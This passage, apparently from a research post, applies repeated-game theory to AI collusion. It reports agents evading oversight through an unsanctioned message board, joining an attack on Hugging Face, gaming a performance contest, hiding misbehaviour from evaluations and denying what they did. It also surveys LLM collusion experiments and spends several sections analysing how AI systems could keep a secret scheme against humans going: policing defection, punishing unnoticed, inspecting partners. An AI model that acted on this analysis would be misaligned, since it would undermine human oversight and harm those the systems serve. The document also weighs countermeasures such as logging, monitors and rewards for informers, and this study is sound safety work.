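People with private signals cooperated as often as people with exact information. They chose the same action as their partner 66% of the time, slightly less than the 72% for players with exact information. Aoyagi and colleagues found that first-round cooperation with private signals was 26% higher than they would have expected in a single round of the same game, based on a large collection of earlier experiments, so general goodwill does not explain all of the cooperation.

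The theoretical problem didn't stop them because the argument that a bad first signal must be a mistake assumes that everyone cooperates in round one. In this experiment, 39% of players with private signals defected then. If a partner has a 39% chance of defecting and signals are wrong 10% of the time, a bad signal raises that chance to 85% and a good one lowers it to 7%. Players therefore had good reason to take a bad signal seriously.

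Sekiguchi's strategies create the same kind of doubt by having players randomise. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that a population with varied strategies can create it without anyone randomising. They estimate that 27% of the players with private signals always defected. Two parties who are each sure that the other intends to cooperate could not rely on this doubt.

The players' strategies also differed between treatments. With exact information, constant defection was the most common strategy, followed by tit-for-tat (18%) and permanent punishment after one defection (12%). With private signals, about 20% of players kept a running count that went up after good signals and down after bad ones, and cooperated as long as it was not negative. Another 10% punished permanently, but only after three bad signals in a row. Both of these rules combine evidence from several rounds, as review strategies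 do, though far more crudely.

The simplest belief-free strategy did not describe people well. It requires players to react more strongly to the latest signal when signals are noisy than when they are exact, because a weaker reaction would no longer deter defection. Under this strategy, people should have cooperated more often after a good signal than after a bad one by 29 percentage points with exact signals and 37 with noisy ones. The actual differences were 35 points with exact signals, 25 with noisy public signals and 30 with noisy private ones. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, summarised by Aoyagi and colleagues, people also reacted more strongly when private signals were more accurate. People seem to discount evidence they don't trust. That is a sensible way to judge a partner, but it weakens the incentive to cooperate when signals are noisy, which is when the strategy requires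 a stronger reaction.

In the published version of the study, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that these changes in strategy reduce the harm noise does to efficiency. Evidence conflicts on whether a little noise harms cooperation at all. The 2015 paper found more cooperation over all rounds with noisy public signals than with exact information, and it reports the same result for Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber. Aoyagi and Fréchette found the opposite. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber changed the payoffs along with the noise, which makes their comparison harder to interpret.

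Everyone in the 2015 study knew the error rate, and after each match the computer revealed every choice and signal from both players. People could therefore learn how often a bad signal had been a false alarm, which partners in a secret agreement might never find out.

Cooperation is much more fragile when people change partners within a group, because each player sees what their current partner does but not what happens between others. In theory, players who are patient enough could deter defection by defecting against everyone once any partner defects on them. Defection would then spread through the group and eventually reach the original defector. Duffy and Ochs found that people in groups of six and fourteen could not sustain cooperation, even where the theory allowed it. Aoyagi and colleagues cite later experiments in which cooperation survived only in very small groups.

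### Price wars in a railroad cartel

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what cartel members could see or what they had agreed. Most statistical tests of Green and Porter's account use records from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads in the 1880s. Its shipping rates alternated between high and low, which could reflect periods of cooperation and price wars.

The dispute is partly about whether these price wars were false alarms, as in Green and Porter's model. Porter's early estimates put the cartel's behaviour in its cooperative periods fairly close to the Cournot level, the outcome without collusion. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette's review, Ellison (1994) re-examined the records, put the cartel much closer to the monopoly level, and found several events that made a switch to a price war more likely.

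Ellison's other findings fit the model less well. The punishments he estimated were too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs of secret price cuts, which should not happen in Green and Porter's equilibrium. Some of the price wars may therefore have been responses to real cheating. If so, the cartel detected and punished cheating well enough to remain profitable, but not well enough to deter every member from cheating.

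Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts price wars in booms instead of slumps. Rojas reports that Ellison found better support for Green and Porter's theory. But Rojas argues that the records are too limited for a direct test, and that most research has looked for switches between high and low prices without establishing what caused them. Many theories of collusion can produce such switches.

### From pricing programs to language models

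Simple pricing programs were the first AI systems that researchers tested for this kind of collusion. The programs that Calvano and co-authors studied in 2021, described earlier, learned to collude while observing only a noisy price. But they learned by trial and error in a single market, so the study could not show what an agent would do in a situation it had not practised.

Language models can read the rules of a new game and play it at once. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which such models colluded on prices, divided markets and coordinated as sellers in auctions. A new difficulty is that the models may know the standard games from their training data. A model that plays tit-for-tat may have worked out that the strategy benefits it, or may be repeating what it has read.

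*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The models played four games, including a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs were each 1 higher than those used here. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, tried every combination of opponents three times, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

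The table gives average payoffs over all four games, with 0 for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round only | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's recent record | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, with the records of partners' partners too | 0.23 |
| A mediator that can act for players who delegate to it | 0.70 |
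| Contracts that transfer points between players | 0.80 |

Every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly always in a single round, so goodwill cannot explain the cooperation in the second row. The rules were otherwise the same, so repetition must have produced it. The models could see exactly what everyone had done in the last three rounds, and the chance of another round was 80%, well above the 50% needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Changing this chance to 70% or 90% made little difference. Deterrence would predict this, since cooperation is an equilibrium in all three cases, but so would a tendency to cooperate whenever a game repeats. Testing a chance below 50% would distinguish the two explanations.

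The results for changing partners show that players can notice and punish defection without getting much cooperation in return. The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so there was little reason to build a good record.

In theory, the longer records should have helped, because if B defected against C, A needs to know what C had done before to tell whether B was cheating or punishing C. But the models did worse with them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that either the extra information itself or the way they presented it was harmful, and note that models often handle long histories poorly.

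The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less. With repeated play, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99, so selection favoured cooperation. Heller's argument suggests that selection should instead destroy cooperation that depends on belief-free strategies. The two results are compatible because these models had an exact record of recent moves and could give each other a strict reason to cooperate.

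The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this could be because the game is simple or appears often in training data.

### When agents rely on reports

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rely on gossip. In each round of the main game, one agent decided whether to give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. No two agents met twice, so the recipient could not repay or punish the donor. In one version, the recipient could post a public message about what the donor had done, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Such messages are an imperfect public signal, because everyone reads the same words but nobody can check them.

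| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

These averages cover only five runs per model, and each agent decided whether to give four times per run. For the three models with the lowest rates under gossip, the results varied a lot from run to run.

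Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence on the role of incentives than most studies of language models. Without gossip, agents could not learn how a donor had behaved before, so they could not punish it, and six of the eight models never gave anything. When the researchers told agents that the game had a fixed end, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip. When they lowered the weight on future payoffs, cooperation generally fell, most clearly among the reasoning models. Some of the other models kept giving when they no longer had an incentive to, so their cooperation must have had another cause.

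When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted anything, the others gave it less and less as bad reports about it accumulated. The researchers then added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than this pair because they learned to disregard the gossip by comparing it with their own experience.

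A recipient in this game has little to gain by lying, since it will never meet the donor again. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how honestly agents would report if they stood to gain or lose from the punishment.

When the messages were replaced with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply if the agents had not agreed what the digits meant. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than they had with full messages. In theory, a single yes-or-no report is enough, but only for players who already know which equilibrium they are playing. The full messages probably helped agents settle on an equilibrium as well as identify who had defected.

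In *Be Careful Who You Trust* by Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), the public record itself was unreliable. Groups of language-model agents played a stag hunt, in which an agent that chose stag got 4 if enough others did the same and nothing otherwise, while an agent that chose hare always got 2. In the main version, each group had five copies of one model, and at least three had to choose stag to get the 4. The researchers tested seven models.

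A program secretly reversed some agents' choices. It put each reversed choice in the public record, had the same model write a reason for it, and used it to decide the outcome. The other agents did not know this could happen.

When the program reversed the choice of one agent in five, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time. When it reversed four in five, the success rate fell to 12%. Liu and colleagues also kept the agents' original choices, which would have produced a successful hunt 78% of the time in the second case. Most of the drop therefore came from the reversals themselves rather than from a loss of trust among the agents. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of them, the record contains only one stag.

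The agents responded somewhat to the false record. They were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier reports showed stag than when none did. But with four agents in five reversed, the honest agents averaged 1.44 per round, less than the 2 they could have secured by always choosing hare. They had at most four rounds to learn, and the instructions asked them to help the group coordinate.

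The experiment tests whether agents can judge each other from an unreliable record. It does not test deterrence, because in a stag hunt nobody gains by defecting when enough others cooperate. From the record, other agents could not tell an agent whose choices the program had reversed from one that had chosen to defect. The experiment changed the reports and the outcomes together, so it cannot isolate the harm done by false reports.

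### Agreeing to collude

In most of these experiments, the opportunity to cooperate was part of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz instead tested whether language models would choose to acquire the means to collude against other players. They offered models a secret channel to one partner or a secret strategic hint shared with that partner. The tool worked only if both players accepted it, and refusing carried no penalty.

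The standard offer openly described the tools as secret and unfair to others. Ten of the twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. The researchers made each offer 500 times to each of the smallest models and 100 times to each of the others.

Those refusals depended on the wording. When the offer still described the tool as private and exclusive but no longer called it unfair, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hint 49%. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0 and 16%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused an openly unfair offer and accepted a neutral one. Some of the newer models later denied having accepted when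 only their public report was visible.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 always accepted the standard offer of a hint, but they nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner, and Claude refused. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to a working alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz used four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to see what happened after acceptance. In one of their two games, *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. With the secret channel, the allies' rate of challenging fell from 98% to 31%, while they bluffed only slightly more. Their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. In 74% of 1,869 secret messages, they agreed not to challenge each other, and in 80% they revealed which cards they held.

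The agreement was easy to police because a player who challenged its ally would do so openly, and the ally would know at once who had broken the promise. The remaining challenges were not necessarily betrayals, because allies were still free to challenge everyone else. The study did not compare allies who could retaliate with allies who could not, so it cannot show whether they stayed loyal out of fear of retaliation or simply because they had promised to. A harder test would let one ally mislead the other about its cards in a way that could pass for an honest mistake, and check whether the other noticed.

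## Defection inside a joint scheme of AI systems against humans

Members of a joint scheme would have many more ways to cheat each other than allies in a card game do. Suppose several AI systems with different goals secretly agree to take resources from the humans they work for and share the gains. Any member could inform the humans, do less than its share of the work, keep shared resources for itself, or build its own goals into something the group makes together.

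How well the others could respond would depend on how the systems were set up, but these are the likely answers:

| Defection | Who gets a signal | Does it identify the defector? | When it arrives | Can the others still punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Informing humans** | The humans | Often not to the other members | Perhaps only when the humans act | Rarely |
| **Withholding effort** | Members who rely on the work | Only if each does a separate task | Soon, but with a lot of noise | Yes |
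| **Diverting resources** | Members who can check the accounts | Usually | At the next check | Yes, if the scheme is still running |
| **Building in its own goals** | Members who can inspect the product | Only with a record of who changed what | Perhaps after the product is in use | Only before it is in use |

### Informing humans

One informer can be enough to end a scheme, and the others may never learn who it was. If system A informs the humans, system B may notice nothing until the humans act, and by then B may have lost the access it would need to retaliate. The humans can also use A's information without revealing its source. Later punishment is therefore a weak deterrent, and A's cooperation depends mostly on whether it expects more from the scheme than from the humans.

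That hope becomes less realistic as the group grows, if members decide independently. If each has a 5% chance of informing at some point, a scheme stays secret 77% of the time with 5 members, 36% with 20 and less than 1% with 100. But similar systems may all make the same decision, in which case adding more of them makes little difference.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found an unsanctioned way to communicate. About 1,200 used a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human and only three to six that considered it.

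Fear of the other agents does not seem to explain this. The few that considered reporting decided it was not their task, saw no easy way to do it, or took the problem to the message board instead. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on their tasks, so they may have been less inclined to object. Most of them also shared the goal of passing a test that many could not pass honestly, so the incident is weak evidence about systems whose goals conflict.

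### Withholding effort

If a member withholds effort by working a little less carefully than it could, the others see slightly worse results, which could have many innocent causes. If all the members contribute to one joint product, they can't tell who is at fault, like Radner's partners. Separate tasks give them a separate signal about each member, but that signal may still be too weak to show whether the member withheld effort.

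To apply Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit, we assume that each round is a day and has the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma. We also assume that each member's task goes badly on 30% of days if the member works properly and on 32% if it withholds effort, and that its developer replaces it after 60 days on average, which makes δ about 0.983.

Detectability is then 0.02²/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.0019. Multiplying this by δ/(1−δ), which is 59, gives 0.11. Any cooperation requires this product to exceed 0.2, so these members could not cooperate in any equilibrium, even if they pooled their evidence over many days. To cooperate, they would have to expect at least 106 days together instead of 60.

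The limit is very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If withholding effort raised the failure rate to 35%, the limit would allow an average payoff of up to 0.78. A member that saves only half as much by withholding effort is also easier to deter, because the detectability required is proportional to the square of that saving.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding among the agents in the OpenAI incident. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Organisers deliberately recruited agents that were close to finishing, which in theory should have been the least willing to help because they had so few rounds left.

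One agent did behave as the theory predicts. It devised a risky experiment that would help the others but, minutes before finishing, cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its own task seemed too high. Many others went ahead, sometimes under pressure. Some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", and some reasoned that they had probably failed already. The prospect of later punishment was not the main reason for this cooperation.

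According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents played an important part. Training that rewards each agent for its own contribution to a group's work could have the opposite effect, because agents may learn to free-ride, claim credit dishonestly, or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. Members of a scheme would then have even less reliable information about each other's effort.

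### Diverting shared resources

A member that takes more than its share of money or computing power leaves clearer evidence than one that works carelessly. If the group keeps accurate accounts for each member, checking them will show who took what. But members of a covert scheme may not want to check often, because each exchange of accounts gives humans another chance to discover the scheme.

Suppose a member that diverts resources gets 2 a day instead of 1 until the next check, checks are always accurate, and the members again expect an average of 60 more days together. The threat of permanent punishment then deters diversion only if the evidence arrives before the weight they put on future payoffs has fallen by half, which takes about 40 days. With a delay of 90 days, they would need to expect about 130 more days together.

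A member could also take everything at once and leave. If the others detected this immediately, the member would lose future cooperation worth 59 days' payoff, so it would be tempted whenever it could seize more than that. A scheme that accumulates resources for a later move becomes more tempting to betray as it gets closer to succeeding.

### Building in one's own goals

A defecting member might gain the most by corrupting a new AI system that the members build together. Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, suggests that very capable systems could share power by creating a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own. They would remove humans from control and then hand all their resources to the successor.

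Ruthenis recognises that each member might try to make the successor favour that member's values. A defector benefits only once the successor is in charge, and by then the others have given up the power to punish it. They therefore have to detect the defection before the handover.

Suppose the members are meant to have equal weight in the successor, and each member's payoff is proportional to its weight. A member that tampers successfully gets everything, and one that the others catch gets nothing. To deter tampering, inspection would have to catch it more than 50% of the time with two members, 80% with five, and 95% with 20, because each honest member has a smaller share to lose in a larger group.

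A subtler change gains less, so a lower chance of detection can deter it. If one of two members tries to raise its weight from 50% to 55%, about a 9% chance of being caught and losing everything is enough to deter it. Deterrence would still fail if small changes were so hard to find that the chance of detection fell below that level.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. Three copies of the same Claude model were each instructed to rewrite a program in a different programming language. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to settle the choice of language with a performance contest. The agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The others accepted the result and gave up their own instructions.

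A joint scheme can survive the possibility of a final betrayal, even though a known last round makes cooperation unravel in the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two evenly matched AI systems might each have a 50% chance of winning a final struggle. If humans would otherwise shut them both down, each could prefer that gamble to remaining under human control. A member that expected to lose would lack that reason to continue and might do better by informing the humans early.

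### Punishing without being noticed

Members of a covert scheme would have to punish each other without alerting the humans, whereas a cartel can punish a cheat with a price war that looks like ordinary competition. When the copies of Claude fought over the program, they locked each other out of accounts and shut down each other's processes, which anyone monitoring the system might have noticed.

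Members can punish a defector by withdrawing cooperation, which humans are less likely to notice than overt punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, no punishment is harsher. But in a large scheme, withdrawing cooperation from everyone because one member defected would hurt the whole scheme. If the members exclude only the defector, it could inform the humans, since it knows what the others have done and no longer gains from keeping quiet. The members might therefore prefer to overlook a small theft, which would give each of them a reason to steal a little.

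A victim could also punish a defector by reporting the whole scheme to humans. This threat is hard to believe if the victim would suffer as much as the defector, but it becomes more credible if humans treat informers well.

Ordinary human actions can also cause false alarms. Suppose a member stops responding on 2% of days when it is loyal and on 10% when it has defected. If the others respond by suspending cooperation with everyone, each member can get an average payoff of 0.75. But suppose developers also restart or pause each system at random on 10% of days. A loyal member is then silent on about 12% of days and a defector on 19%. Silence becomes too weak a sign of defection, and the members would lose more from collective punishment than they gained by cooperating.

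Patient members could still cooperate if they had separate information about each member and punished defectors individually. Restarts would reduce detectability from 0.33 to 0.05.

The OpenAI agents faced similar uncertainty. Many were restarted without explanation, and Anderson notes that OpenAI cleared their first message board without realising what it was. In one case that Wijk and colleagues describe, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not answer. The others waited, announced a deadline and then replaced the file. When the missing agent returned, it thanked them. In another case, an agent that found an unexpected change to shared files suspected that somebody careless or malicious had made it.

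Agents also sometimes posted under the wrong name. After one such accident, some began to sign important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents adopted signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent, however, acted on a signed message without checking it. A signature can show who made a promise or an accusation, but not whether the sender kept the promise or told the truth.

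### Would very capable systems cooperate anyway?

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that developers could prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than people, and he restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Collusion is harder, he argues, when there are many different systems that can communicate little, see little of each other's actions and know little about their situation, and when each makes a single decision instead of interacting repeatedly. It is harder still if a single defector can make the attempt fail.

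Drexler thinks developers already have practical reasons to build systems this way. They can have several systems propose answers and others look for mistakes, and they can use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems.

Repeated-game theory supports some of these measures more strongly than others. A system with no memory and no later rounds can't punish anyone, and poor observability makes defections harder to detect. Group size is less of an obstacle to cooperation if the group has good information about each member. Diversity makes it harder for members to predict each other, but it does not remove the gains from cooperating.

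Drexler mainly discusses systems that answer questions, and he claims only that some arrangements can resist collusion. Agents that work together on a project for weeks would meet many of the conditions that he says make collusion easier. Developers may also fail to create the conditions they intended. For example, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that ended up sharing a message board.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that it would be overconfident to expect this to work on much smarter systems. He argued that if 20 such systems could all benefit from cooperating, they would look for a way to do it. Each could model how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Their goals could differ, as long as they were not exact opposites. Humans could not join the agreement because they could not model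 the systems well enough.

Yudkowsky does not expect a formal proof of this and accepts that some possible groups of 20 superintelligent systems would include a defector. Weaker systems might also fail to cooperate, but he doubts they could do enough to protect people from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler replies that more limited systems could help people prepare strong defences first, and that ruling out a promising approach to safety requires something close to a proof.

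Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly arguing about different mechanisms. Drexler's conditions make it harder for systems to observe and punish each other. Yudkowsky's systems would cooperate because they could predict each other's reasoning, which may not require any later punishment. Poor monitoring would not stop that kind of cooperation, although it might fail if the systems predicted each other poorly.

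Ruthenis accepts that route but thinks a simpler argument is enough. Powerful groups that hate each other often still cooperate to exploit weaker ones, because they can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail. In Ruthenis's example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so each soon learns what the tribe has offered the other and can make the other a better offer.

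One commenter on the essay objects that colonial powers fought each other constantly, and that some peoples did much better than others depending on which power they sided with. The commenter expects AI systems with different goals to form only temporary coalitions. Systems that partly shared human values might side with humans, while the others would cooperate out of necessity and turn on each other if they won. A temporary coalition would still be dangerous if it lasted long enough to remove humans from control.

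Another commenter doubts that the systems could negotiate at all, because developers could have each system handle a request and then forget it, without letting it know who sent the request or whether anyone was watching. Agents with long-running tasks and shared records do not work this way.

Faster communication would help AI systems agree on terms and choose among equilibria, but it would not by itself show whether members were keeping to the agreement. A member that had diverted resources could send reassuring messages as quickly as an honest one. Communication improves monitoring only if members can check reports against each other or against reliable records.

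### Could AI systems monitor each other better than firms?

The firms in Stigler's model had to guess from their own sales whether a rival was cheating. AI systems might instead have a detailed log of each member's actions, which would give them a separate and nearly exact signal about each one. But developers usually control these logs. Accurate records of who contributed to a scheme would help members police each other and also give humans evidence against them. Idowu and colleagues recommend that developers record agents' messages, actions and changes to memory by default.

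More capable systems may also be better at noticing lies. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest sources. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the source lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. However, the liar followed a script, and a more capable conspirator might also be better at lying.

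A common origin could help systems predict each other, but it does not guarantee trust. The agents that fought over the program were copies of the same model, and they quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time. Drexler points out that developers who use several systems to check an answer should treat copies as a single source of information.

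AI systems would gain their greatest advantage over firms by reading each other's code or weights. If A could tell from B's weights what B wanted and how it would behave, A would not need to watch what B did. A could also choose partners that would cooperate even without the incentive that a repeated game gives selfish players, and so would still cooperate in the last round.

The inspection would not have to be perfect. Suppose two systems play the standard prisoner's dilemma once, and each cooperates only if its inspection indicates that the other will do the same. If inspections are right with probability a, such a system can expect 2a−1 from cooperating with a similar partner, if it has judged that partner correctly. A system that always defects can expect 2(1−a). The conditional cooperator does better if a is above 75%. Inspections would need the same accuracy in detecting a subtle plan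 to betray the others at the end.

Current methods are far from able to read a trained network's goals directly. In 2026, Anthropic found that training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced bad behaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Such training makes misalignment harder to detect. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes a related problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's evaluations because it had recognised that they were tests. An AI system that tested its partners in a scheme would have to allow for both problems.

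Looking inside the network can help. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a 2026 research review, describes an interpretability tool that builds on models' ability to report on their own internal states. The tool can suggest what might be wrong with a model, but auditors need independent evidence to confirm it. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A partner planning to defect at the moment the scheme succeeds would be harder to catch.

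Inspection also has to cover the version of the system that will act. If B's developer updated B after A had inspected it, A would have to inspect it again. Systems from rival companies might have no access to each other's weights.

Ruthenis assumes that superintelligent systems would overcome these difficulties, because they would learn to specify values precisely to pursue their own. They might also find a cryptographic way to approve a successor only if it had the promised values. Nobody has shown that such a guarantee is possible for trained networks. With the same methods, humans could verify AI systems, but Ruthenis expects the systems to keep any solution secret. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether humans or AI systems first learn to verify a network's goals.

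### Rewarding informers

Competition authorities often promise immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the European truck cartel, in which MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel to the European Commission. They propose a similar rule for AI agents. The first agent to report collusion and provide its records would escape sanctions and keep or improve its payoff, and later informers would get less.

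Suppose a scheme gives each member a payoff of 1 a day and would last an average of 60 more days if nobody interfered. To persuade a member to inform, humans would have to offer it more than 60 days' payoff. If they also had a 5% chance of uncovering the scheme each day, staying silent would be worth about 15 days' payoff. If there were also a 5% chance each day that another member would inform first, staying silent would be worth about 9. Penalties for members who stayed silent would lower that further.

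Monitoring and rewards therefore make each other more effective, and a system that fears others will inform first can hurry to confess. But humans may have little to offer a system that expects the scheme to give it lasting control over the future. The system also has to believe that humans will keep their promise to reward it. Such offers might work best on systems that expect developers to replace them soon, or that expect the other members to betray them at the end.

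Protecting members from punishment can also weaken a scheme. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed for pricing programs. The platform guarantees the revenue of the first program that cuts its price, but pays only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. The threat of a price war then no longer deters a price cut. If the rule works as intended, prices fall immediately and the platform never has to pay.

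Developers can also add agents to look for collusion. Some could work alongside the agents they monitor and earn a bounty for each report that an overseer confirms, while others could just observe. Even imperfect reports could make collusion riskier. Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models, because similar models may fail in the same way.

False reports are a serious problem. Suppose developers oversee 10,000 groups of agents, of which 100 are colluding. If informers report 80% of the colluding groups and falsely accuse 5% of the others, only 80 of the 575 reports will be true. Human informers can often provide documents or testimony, whereas an AI agent might offer only a summary or a probability that investigators find hard to check. Agents might accuse competitors for their own benefit, or take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the rewards. Some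 agents might have learned to collude without any internal representation of it that they could report.

Rewards for informing could help a scheme to police itself. If A can inform on B for stealing from it, and loses little by doing so, B has a stronger reason not to steal. But the same reward gives A a reason to inform when B has done nothing wrong, so humans would want to make it attractive enough that a member does better by informing even when the others have been loyal.

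Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents different information, delaying or combining what they learn about each other, changing their partners and hiding their identities. These measures would make cheating harder to detect and punish, but they would hinder legitimate teamwork too. They could also interfere with rewards for informing, since an agent that can't tell what its partners are doing has little to report, and one whose identity keeps changing may not fear later sanctions. Developers could avoid part of this problem by hiding agents' identities from each other while keeping a permanent record of them for human investigators.
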